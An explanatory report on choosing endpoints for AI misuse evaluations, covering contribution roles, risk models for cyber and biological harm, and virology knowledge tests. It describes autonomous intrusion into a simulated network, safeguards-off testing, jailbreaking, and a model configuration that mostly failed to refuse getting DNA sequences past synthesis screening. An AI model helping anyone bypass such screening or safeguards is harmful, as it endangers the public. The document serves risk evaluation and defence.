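# Choosing what to measure for each way AI can contribute to harm

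## What an endpoint is and how AI can add to a harm

AI developers and several governments test whether new models could contribute to serious harm, mainly through cyberattacks and biological weapons. In some tests, a model answers exam questions or works unattended on a simulated computer network. Others compare people using a model with people using only a search engine, or check whether a security filter catches what a model produces. These tests measure different things, so a reader who confuses their results will overestimate or underestimate the danger.

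*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 per successful run, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

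AISI measured how often an unaided AI agent reached one narrow goal, how long it took and how much it cost. This does not show that anyone with $168 can now break into a well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the institute's own caveats. The network ran automated protection software but had no security team, human or AI, to respond. A router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The result is still a large change from a model that failed every time. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, but he cautioned that the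 test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### Endpoints, surrogates and comparators

Medical researchers have settled terms for this problem. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, run jointly by the US drug regulator and the US medical research agency, defines an endpoint as "a precisely defined variable intended to reflect an outcome of interest", which researchers analyse statistically to answer a particular question. A precise definition typically covers the type of assessment, its timing, the tools used, and the rule for combining several assessments of one person. In AISI's test, the outcome of interest was the compromise of a hardened company network. The much narrower endpoint was whether the agent recovered the password hash (the scrambled form in which a computer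 stores a password) of one administrator account.

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome researchers care about because that outcome is too rare, slow or dangerous to measure. In medicine, that outcome is how a patient feels, functions or survives. Researchers expect a surrogate to predict a benefit to the patient, not to measure it directly, and the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group grades surrogates by the evidence for that expectation. A validated surrogate has clinical data that give strong evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation.

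The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous case of a plausible surrogate that failed. Frequent premature heartbeats are a risk factor for sudden death in people who have survived a heart attack. Drugs could suppress those beats, and it seemed reasonable that doing so would save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, and the premature beats subsided in 1,727 of them (75 percent). They then randomly assigned those 1,727 to continue on an active drug or take a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already done well on the surrogate.

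Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on these drugs (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

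The placebo group was the trial's comparator, the condition against which the investigators judged the drugs. Without it, they could have mistaken 56 deaths among 730 heart-attack survivors for the number expected from the disease alone. Tests of AI need comparators for the same reason. If six in ten beginners complete a task with a model's help, that figure means little unless we also know how many complete it with only the internet.

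Nearly every endpoint in AI risk testing is a surrogate, since nobody can run a trial whose outcome is a real attack. Developers sometimes acknowledge this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of EUREKA-Bench, an internal test of whether a model can invent new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to foresee, and calls the test "a useful proxy for this capability". It thus infers general scientific creativity from a novel, accurate method for predicting, say, protein stability, and a risk of dangerous research from that creativity. Each step is plausible, but so was the step from premature heartbeats to sudden death. By the medical scale, EUREKA-Bench looks like a candidate surrogate.

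Two results from biology also point in different directions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 article by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that non-experts using a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. It also reports that a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing a multistage task. A written protocol may still be a fair surrogate for laboratory work, but that needs separate evidence.

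### Five ways to change a harm pathway

A harm pathway is the sequence of steps an actor must complete to cause a specified harm. Cybersecurity specialists call this sequence a kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It advises developers to find the bottlenecks in the chain, which are the steps that most obstruct attackers, and to test whether a model gets through them significantly better than other available resources do.

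Musheno describes the same idea as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to reach it: expertise, money, materials, staff, access. A state or a trained expert already has much of the ladder, and AI can add some of the missing rungs. The remaining gap is the actor's distance to harm. A high gate means that the harm is difficult to cause, not necessarily that it is severe. On this account, a capability is dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on causing a harm. It becomes significantly dangerous when it lets more people cause the harm, or substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they can do it.

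CSIS asks evaluators to record the resulting change in "speed, scale, reliability, concealment, or required expertise". This list is a proposal and is not based on an experiment, but it divides the subject usefully. With small adjustments, it gives five contribution roles, or ways AI can change a harm pathway.

Skill uplift is the gain in what people can do with AI over what they can do with the comparator. For example, someone with no laboratory training receives skill uplift if they can plan a procedure with a model but could not do so with textbooks and web searches. Two endpoints help assess this gain. Knowledge accuracy, the share of expert-level questions that a model answers correctly, is easier to measure. In the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, the model scored about 61 percent on a test of practical virology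 on which the expert baseline is 21.6 percent. However, no beginners took part, and a model's ability to answer is only a precondition for a person's ability to act. Task performance is a more direct endpoint because it compares how well people do with the model to how well similar people do without it.

Efficiency is the saving in time or money on a task the actor could already do. A fraud gang that pays a translator and waits a day to get its messages in Portuguese can have a model translate them in a minute. The gang gains no new knowledge or ability. The endpoints are the hours and money spent per task.

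If the same gang uses the saving to write to ten thousand people a week instead of two hundred, AI has contributed scale. The endpoint is throughput, which is the number of targets attacked or successes achieved per unit of time. Autonomous operation matters most here. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the expertise and availability of human operators limit human-assisted attacks, while a fully autonomous system could work continuously and attack many targets at once.

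Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions, so its endpoint is the success rate over repeated attempts. If an intruder used to get in on one attempt in twenty and now gets in on one in four with a model's help, reliability has increased, even if each attempt takes as long as before. AISI's 12 out of 12 is a success rate, and its stated conditions include the absence of a security team.

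Evasion means getting a harmful item past a detector, such as malware past an antivirus program or a dangerous DNA order past a DNA manufacturer's screening software. It is the narrower and more measurable part of what Musheno calls concealment. The endpoint for evasion is the bypass rate, the share of harmful items that the detector fails to flag at a stated setting. The definition has to include the setting because an operator can make almost any detector catch more harmful items by accepting more false alarms.

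| Role | What AI changes | Endpoint | Suitable comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill uplift | What a person is able to do | Knowledge accuracy; task performance | Expert scores for knowledge; similar people with only the internet for tasks |
| Efficiency | Time or money spent on a task the actor could already do | Hours and cost per task | The same actor's usual method |
| Scale | How many targets an operation reaches | Throughput: targets or successes per unit of time | The same operation without AI |
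| Reliability | How often an attempt works | Success rate over repeated attempts | Attempts without AI under the same conditions |
| Evasion | Whether a detector flags a harmful item | Bypass rate at a stated setting | Items made without AI, same detector and setting |

Endpoints can change independently. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short single-skill challenges. Average success rose from 94 to 100 percent on simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51 to 52 percent on evasion. An analyst who saw only the first two results would probably have guessed that evasion had improved as well.

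A higher success rate can also make up for fewer targets, and vice versa, which is one reason people confuse the two measures. A gang that sends 1,000 fraudulent messages a day and fools 1 percent of the recipients has ten victims a day, and so does a gang that sends 100 and fools 10 percent. The second gang looks ten times as dangerous by success rate but a tenth as dangerous by number of targets. Anyone who wants to know the number of victims has to measure both or count successes directly.

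### The same capability for different actors

A role describes what a capability does for someone, so one capability can fill several roles. For example, a model might be good at working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. A novice who would otherwise have given up can now continue, which is skill uplift. An experienced virologist would have found the fault anyway, perhaps after two days in the literature, so the model saves them that time, which is efficiency. For a laboratory that repeats the procedure many times, the same advice may raise the share of attempts that work.

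The choice of endpoint therefore depends on the actor. Experts may show no gain on a test of what they can accomplish, because they could already do the task, even if AI saves them a lot of time. Timing novices does not work if none of them finishes without the model, because there is no baseline time from which to calculate a saving. The comparator must also suit the actor. For a novice it is the internet, while for an expert it is colleagues, specialist software and a stocked laboratory.

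Musheno describes a case in which nearly all the benefit went to experts. In research from August 2026, scientists used AI models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, 16 of which produced viable viruses. The work required expert researchers, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A novice gains very little from such a tool, but a well-equipped laboratory or a technically capable insider may gain a good deal.

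The Frontier Model Forum finds that the cyber thresholds its member developers set for themselves focus on substantial help to people with little expertise and on fully autonomous attacks, and generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups. It acknowledges that such groups may be the most capable of doing great harm, though they may get less immediate value from the tools. If AI helps these groups mostly by saving time and adding scale, a test designed around beginners will not measure that help.

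### System cards and testing with safeguards off

Developers publish many of these measurements in a system card, a report released with a model that covers its capabilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, followed by chapters on safeguards and on threat modelling, the analysis of who might misuse the model and how. In biology, it separates the evaluations for OpenAI's "High" capability level from those for the more serious "Critical" level.

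Many capability figures come from a safeguards-off model, a test version with its refusals or misuse filters disabled. A model that refuses a task earns no marks for it, even if it could have done it, so refusals can make a capable model look weak. According to SecureBio, users might also get around a filter by jailbreaking, which means manipulating the model or its filters with specially worded requests, and a developer might disable the filter for trusted customers. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing at three stages: before they apply safeguards, to find the maximum capability; afterwards, to see how far the safeguards reduce it; and again as close to release as possible.

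SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much results can differ between configurations of the same underlying model. The task was to get sequences past DNA synthesis screening. The version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8 percent, while every version with the full public safeguards refused every request. A third version, which kept the refusals trained into the model but lacked the external filters, refused only 2.1 percent of requests, although earlier OpenAI test versions had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time. Published scores need to be labeled with the configuration that produced them, because the 69.8 percent score measures capability and the refusal rates measure protection.

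In the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI warns that performance with safeguards disabled does not reflect performance in public deployment. A safeguards-off score is also not a firm upper limit, since AISI expects, according to Help Net Security, that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve the models' results. The safeguards-off score is the relevant one for someone who holds a model's weights, because that person can retrain the model to undo its refusals. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading ones by four to six months, and he expects abilities comparable to Astra's to appear in them during 2027.

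## Risk models that turn each contribution into a quantity

The five contribution roles give an evaluator five candidate endpoints but do not show which matters most for a given harm. A risk model helps by combining them in one calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the product of three terms: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. For deliberate misuse, it splits the frequency into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI can change these for different reasons. AI may tempt more people to attack by improving their odds of success, and it lets each of them attack more often by speeding up the work.

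If the chance of getting past a detector also has a term of its own, the equation becomes:

**expected harm per year = capable actors × attempts per actor × chance an attempt works × chance it passes the detector × damage per success**

Skill uplift increases the number of capable actors, and estimating that number requires a separate kind of study. Efficiency and scale both affect the number of attempts per actor. Reliability is the chance that an attempt works, and evasion is the chance that it gets past the detector. None of the five roles covers damage per successful attempt, although AI could increase it by helping actors reach more valuable targets.

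The chance that an attempt works has to mean the chance that it works once it is past the detector, or the calculation will count some failures twice. For example, AISI's simulated company network was running automated protection software, so the success rates measured there already include that software's effect. Multiplying them by a bypass rate for the same software would count that effect again.

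### A worked example

Suppose 200 people can commit a certain kind of fraud and each tries five times a year. Half of the attempts get past the bank's detector, and 10 percent of those work, which gives 200 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 50 successes a year. If each success costs the victim $20,000, the expected harm is $1 million a year. These numbers and the variations on them below are invented.

| Change | Calculation | Successes per year |
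|---|---|---|
| None | 200 × 5 × 0.10 × 0.5 | 50 |
| Actors rise from 200 to 300 | 300 × 5 × 0.10 × 0.5 | 75 |
| Attempts rise from 5 to 10 | 200 × 10 × 0.10 × 0.5 | 100 |
| Chance of working rises from 10 to 15 percent | 200 × 5 × 0.15 × 0.5 | 75 |
| Chance of passing rises from 50 to 80 percent | 200 × 5 × 0.10 × 0.8 | 80 |
| Attempts rise to 10 and chance of working to 15 percent | 200 × 10 × 0.15 × 0.5 | 150 |

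Doubling the attempts alone adds 50 successes, and the better success rate alone adds 25. Together they add 100, not 75, because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate. Modest gains therefore compound quickly. If AI raised each of the first four factors by half, there would be about 253 successes a year, five times as many as before. An evaluator who tested only one factor would report a 50 percent increase.

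The factors also differ in how much they can increase. Half of the attempts already pass the detector, so perfect evasion could at most double the harm, while the number of actors has no such limit. For a similar reason, Murray and colleagues save their experts' time in their cyber work by not asking for a new estimate where a step already succeeds more than 85 percent of the time.

It is harder to tell which quantity a time saving changes. Suppose each fraudster has 200 hours a year and needs 40 hours to prepare an attempt, which allows five attempts. An AI model that halves the preparation time leaves enough hours for ten, but each attempt also needs a fresh bank account to receive the money, and a fraudster can get only seven a year. Attempts therefore rise to seven and successes to 70, and each fraudster has 60 hours left over. The resource that runs out first limits the number of attempts,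 and in a laboratory that may be equipment or materials rather than time for reading and planning. The saving still lowers the expected time spent per success. The fraudsters might also spend the spare hours on better preparation, which would raise the success rate.

### When the factors move together

The equation multiplies averages, which gives the right answer only if the factors are independent. Factors are independent when knowing one, such as the number of actors, doesn't help predict another, such as how often attempts work, but in practice they are often linked.

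Skill uplift is an obvious case. If a model brings 200 novices into the fraud, the number of actors doubles, and the equation gives 100 successes if the success rate stays at 10 percent. But if only 2 percent of the novices' attempts that get past the detector succeed, they add 10 successes, for a total of 60. The average success rate falls to 6 percent, so an analyst who tracked only that rate would think the fraudsters had become less dangerous.

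AI capabilities also tend to rise together. For example, a model that is useful for writing malware is likely to be useful for hiding it too (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draws on a workshop with 22 experts and finds that most current risk models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified".

The mistake affects the extremes more than the average. Suppose a new model has an even chance of doubling the number of fraudsters and an even chance of doubling their success rate. If these outcomes are independent, the average forecast is 112.5 successes, and the worst case of 200 has a probability of one in four. If both depend on the same underlying ability, so that either both happen or neither does, the average rises only to 125, but the probability of the worst case doubles to one in two.

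Defenders also react. Ten attempts per fraudster should produce 100 successes, but a bank that notices the surge may tighten its detector until only 40 percent of attempts get through, which leaves 80 successes. Jackson and colleagues criticise most existing models for describing a fixed attack against a fixed defence. But correcting for every such link between factors takes a lot of work, because five factors form ten pairs, ten factors form 45, and each link added to the model requires another estimate.

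### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

The chance that an attempt works depends on many steps, and making one of them easier may change very little. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's method for finding the steps where AI would make the most difference. They argue that sophisticated attacks have been limited to well-resourced groups because some steps are slow or expensive, or demand rare skills. They think the main danger from AI is that it could make those steps far faster, cheaper and less dependent on rare skills.

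They propose to track this with a representative basket of attack types, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods. They chose seven types after analysing more than 12,000 real instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents. The types are phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two common attacks on websites, and exploiting software flaws that the maker does not yet know about.

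To find the expensive phases of a cyberattack, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the cost of 13 major past attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. For each phase, the experts estimated the working days and direct expenses that a Google security specialist of median skill would need without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the time into money at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10 percent of the total resources. On average, weaponization (preparing the malicious tools) took 36 percent of the total, reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) took 19 percent, and installing a lasting foothold took 3 percent.

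These shares limit how much a time saving can help an attacker. If AI made weaponization free, an attack with this average profile would cost 64 percent of what it did before, so a gang with a fixed budget could afford at most 56 percent more attempts. Making installation free would allow only 3 percent more attempts.

The shares are rough because the experts covered only 13 attacks, and at most two experts estimated the costs of each attack. The 2020 SolarWinds intrusion alone raises the average share for the final phase, in which attackers carry out their aim, from 11 to 17.6 percent. The experts also estimated costs for a competent professional, not a novice, so this analysis is a better guide to efficiency than to skill uplift.

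For each bottleneck, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest four metrics, which fit four of the contribution roles:

- Time to completion compares the AI's time with that of a human or of non-AI tools, and so measures efficiency.
- Success rate measures reliability.
- Capability level required is an estimate of the expertise a user still needs, inferred for example from how complex the prompts have to be. It is an indirect measure of skill uplift.
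- Scalability is the AI's ability to repeat the task across many targets.

Evasion has no metric of its own, although some of the tests involve it. The plan is to combine the results into a "cost differential score". A model would score higher if it could do more to disrupt the economics of attacking.

Google DeepMind's actual test was much narrower. Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, which require finding a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The model had 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn, and succeeded if the hidden text appeared. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the trivial challenges, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40 percent on operational security (avoiding discovery and attribution), 30 percent on malware development, 11 percent on information gathering and 6 percent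 on exploiting vulnerabilities.

All of these are success rates. Rodriguez and colleagues report no completion times against a human baseline, no estimate of the expertise a user would need, no number of targets and no numerical cost differential score. They conclude that the AI of the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale, but the challenges measured neither, so that conclusion has to rest on their other evidence. The reported success rate is also out of date. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100 percent on Irregular's simulated network attacks, which gives some idea of the progress, though the challenges were different.

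### The nine cyber risk models

In December 2025, a group led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published nine models of different attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Each model quantifies four factors: the number of actors, attempts per actor per year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. The group treats detection as part of the chance of success. They leave out a separate evasion step where failures at other steps already reflect detection, to avoid counting it twice.

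In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues estimate the probability of completing each step rather than its cost. They explain that a cost estimate has to convert time, money and knowledge into a common unit, which a probability doesn't require. They concede that cost gives a simpler notion of uplift.

The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between. The group broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. An attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds, so the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous one worked. Small improvements at every step therefore greatly raise the overall probability. Ten steps that each succeed 80 percent of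 the time give an 11 percent chance overall, while ten steps at 90 percent give 35 percent.

The group first estimated a baseline without useful AI, from incident records and other data mostly gathered before attackers widely adopted it. To convert an AI model's test scores into new values for the factors, they then used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them.

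For each factor, they chose the more relevant benchmark and picked five of its tasks, ordered by difficulty. For each task, they asked experts to suppose it was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate the factor for attackers with full access to that model. The factor might be the chance that a criminal group could develop a certain type of malware. The five answers form a curve relating benchmark performance to the factor, which anyone can later use to estimate the factor for a new AI model.

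Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, because that scenario by itself required up to five estimates for each of ten factors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios, prompted to play five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

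A simulation then repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplied the values, which produced a distribution of annual damage instead of a single figure. Each draw took all its values from the same expert to keep some of the links between factors, since an expert who expects many more attackers may also expect them to succeed more often.

The group defined current AI as the best available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55 percent of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent had solved 12.5 percent of BountyBench. With AI at that level, estimated annual damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do all the benchmark tasks, which is probably the more relevant case by now. None of the four factors was the main driver in every scenario. Attempts per actor was never the main driver,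 because the simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them. The bank accounts in the fraud example were the same kind of constraint.

Some of the more striking results are weakly supported. The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, but they also tended to replace the baseline's lopsided ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The largest increase from current AI was in phishing by amateurs, but neither benchmark directly tests social engineering (manipulating people), so that estimate depends on extrapolating from hacking puzzles to persuasive emails.

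These risk estimates are very uncertain. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps multiply, so if the estimates of actors, attempts and damage were each 70 percent too low, the true total would be about 37 times the estimate. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones.

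The human experts also disagreed with each other, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. A few very high values pulled their average above the middle half of the distribution. Even these wide ranges reflect only uncertainty about average annual damage, not the chance of a single exceptionally destructive attack. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

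### Judgement in the mapping

One objection is that no data link solving a given Cybench task to a given number of extra ransomware gangs. Experts have to estimate that link, and their guesses can look like measurements once they are used in a calculation.

Murray and colleagues accept that no verifiable data support the link. They would prefer controlled studies that compare attack success with and without AI, but these are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one on state hackers attacking espionage targets. Such studies also cover only the AI that exists today, while a curve over benchmark tasks extends to more capable systems. Nuclear engineers rely on structured expert judgement too. When the numbers are published, critics can say exactly which estimate they dispute and check predictions against events. If a model predicted ten times as much damage and recorded losses hardly changed,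 that would be strong evidence against the model.

The group's checks give this reply limited support. In one, they altered three of the 12 baseline probabilities given to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. That is reassuring about the baseline, where past attacks provide evidence, but it does not test the estimates of what AI adds. In another, the simulated experts' estimates for the same AI model based on Cybench and on BountyBench differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, but an estimator that made the same error each time would also pass this check.

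The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers can specify in advance how a reactor might fail, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom helped write the risk models, make this point. They also say that the models rely on expert judgement partly to compensate for poor evaluations, and they consider it circular to use AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems. The predictions will also be hard to test against events, because sources give different figures for the damage from attacks and incident records seldom show whether AI played a part.

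Developers who don't use a risk model still have to make the judgement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers mostly set thresholds for capabilities because thresholds for risk are hard to apply reliably, and how test performance translates into risk remains an open question. A developer who acts on a benchmark score has to assume some answer, usually without writing it down. In the nine risk models, the assumption is at least written down, so others can dispute it.

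Risk models are also more useful for comparisons than for totals. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful. In the fraud example, reducing the share of attempts that get past the detector from 50 percent to 25 percent halves the number of successes whether there are 200 fraudsters or 2,000, so a bad estimate of their number doesn't affect the conclusion. But the conclusion would be wrong if the fraudsters responded to the new detector by making twice as many attempts.

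## Knowledge tests as evidence of skill uplift

The number of people capable of causing a harm is hard to observe, so developers look for skill uplift by testing whether a model can answer expert questions, which is easier to measure. Such tests are their most common kind for biological weapons. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

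### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to test whether a model can give the help a virologist gets from an experienced colleague when an experiment fails. Each of the 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, usually with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists supplied more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and the writers and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts and dropped those they could answer by searching the web. The test concentrates on methods with both beneficial and dangerous uses, but SecureBio left out a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

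The usual format is stricter than an ordinary multiple-choice exam. The model sees between four and ten statements and must select every true one and no false ones, with no credit for a partly correct answer. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024, compared with one time in four on an exam with four options and one right answer. Models also score lower in the strict format than when they write free answers, as Ho and Berg point out, so VCT scores from different formats are not comparable.

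For the human comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions only from the areas of expertise they had named. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1 percent in 2025, and SecureBio now puts the expert baseline at 21.6 percent.

The strict scoring partly explains this low figure. An expert who judges 80 percent of individual statements correctly would get all seven statements in a question right only about 21 percent of the time, if the errors are independent. The choice of questions also contributes, because SecureBio wanted problems that people are likely to get wrong without experienced guidance.

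A third reason is that the answer key records what several virologists agreed on, while the experts taking the test worked alone. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying their field's consensus. Models are good at it, perhaps because their training data contain the advice of many specialists. The baseline therefore measures how well a virologist answers without asking anyone else, and it gives little evidence of how well that person works in a laboratory.

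### Scores and refusals

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to outscore the median virologist. OpenAI's models show how far scores have risen since. The figures below come from SecureBio, including its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Model | Release or test date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0 percent |
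| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 58 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61 percent |

GPT-5.5 already outscored every virologist who had taken the test. In its report of 2 December 2026, SecureBio found that the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did slightly better than earlier models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers a few pathogens of particular concern for misuse. The new model did worse than earlier ones on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers standard laboratory methods, and on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 free-answer questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

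These scores are refusal-corrected, meaning SecureBio leaves out the questions a model refused and calculates accuracy on the rest. If a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right, its score is 70 percent, although a user would have received only seven correct answers. The correction keeps refusals from lowering a knowledgeable model's score, but the remaining questions may be easier than the refused ones.

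This happened with Claude Opus 4. It refused more than 90 percent of the human pathogen test but still scored higher than GPT-5.5, which refused almost nothing. SecureBio marks such results with a warning sign on its charts. Testing a model with its safeguards off largely avoids the problem.

SecureBio has also revised the VCT and describes the new version, VCT-v2, as "more shortcut-resistant". A shortcut is a way to find the right answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. For example, if question writers tend to make true statements longer than false ones, a model can do well by choosing the long ones. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), VCT-v2 came out in July 2026 with 279 questions, and experts scored 21.1 percent on the text-only part. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on both versions, so any shortcuts the revision removed probably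 explain little of its original score. But the two versions may differ in difficulty, which would hide some of the effect.

### Older tests and saturation

Before the VCT, developers relied mainly on two easier sets of questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its makers wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model could be a useful research assistant. In one part, models must find errors inserted into published protocols. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what a good score implies about misuse.

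By June 2025, both tests were largely saturated, meaning the best models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could barely distinguish between them. Models can beat the expert baseline without saturating a test. Anthropic called the VCT saturated in 2025 because models had beaten the experts, but the best score then was 43.8 percent, and Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was probably mistaken.

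The VCT still has room for improvement, but nobody knows how much. SecureBio has found a few questions on which models consistently disagree with the answer key, which may be wrong in those cases. The underlying difficulty, which Donoughe describes in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, is that once models outperform the best scientists, those scientists can no longer supply the correct answers. Donoughe, who used to direct SecureBio's AI group, suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments, which anyone can then check.

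OpenAI has started to do this with a test called Bio-Probe, which Turner describes. A model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis, and the correct answers come from 21 unpublished results that seven academics shared with the company. The sample is small, and Donoughe warns that the approach does not work for new ideas or theories, whose value may take years to become clear.

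### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

A model that fails multiple-choice questions about a fully described laboratory problem probably lacks the knowledge to guide a novice through that problem. A low score is therefore good evidence against skill uplift, provided that the testers got the model's best performance and the questions cover the knowledge that matters.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the VCT and the human pathogen test in this way. Meta's programming model scored no higher than other openly available models and about the same as experts. Meta concluded that it posed no risk beyond that of existing AI and released it. Only the comparison with other models supports that conclusion, because a model as good as a virologist could still help someone without access to one.

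A high score is much less conclusive, since the user still has to ask the right question, understand the answer and act on it. VCT questions come from experts who know which details matter, but a novice may not notice those details. SecureBio partly accepts this objection, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can teach a beginner enough to use expert advice.

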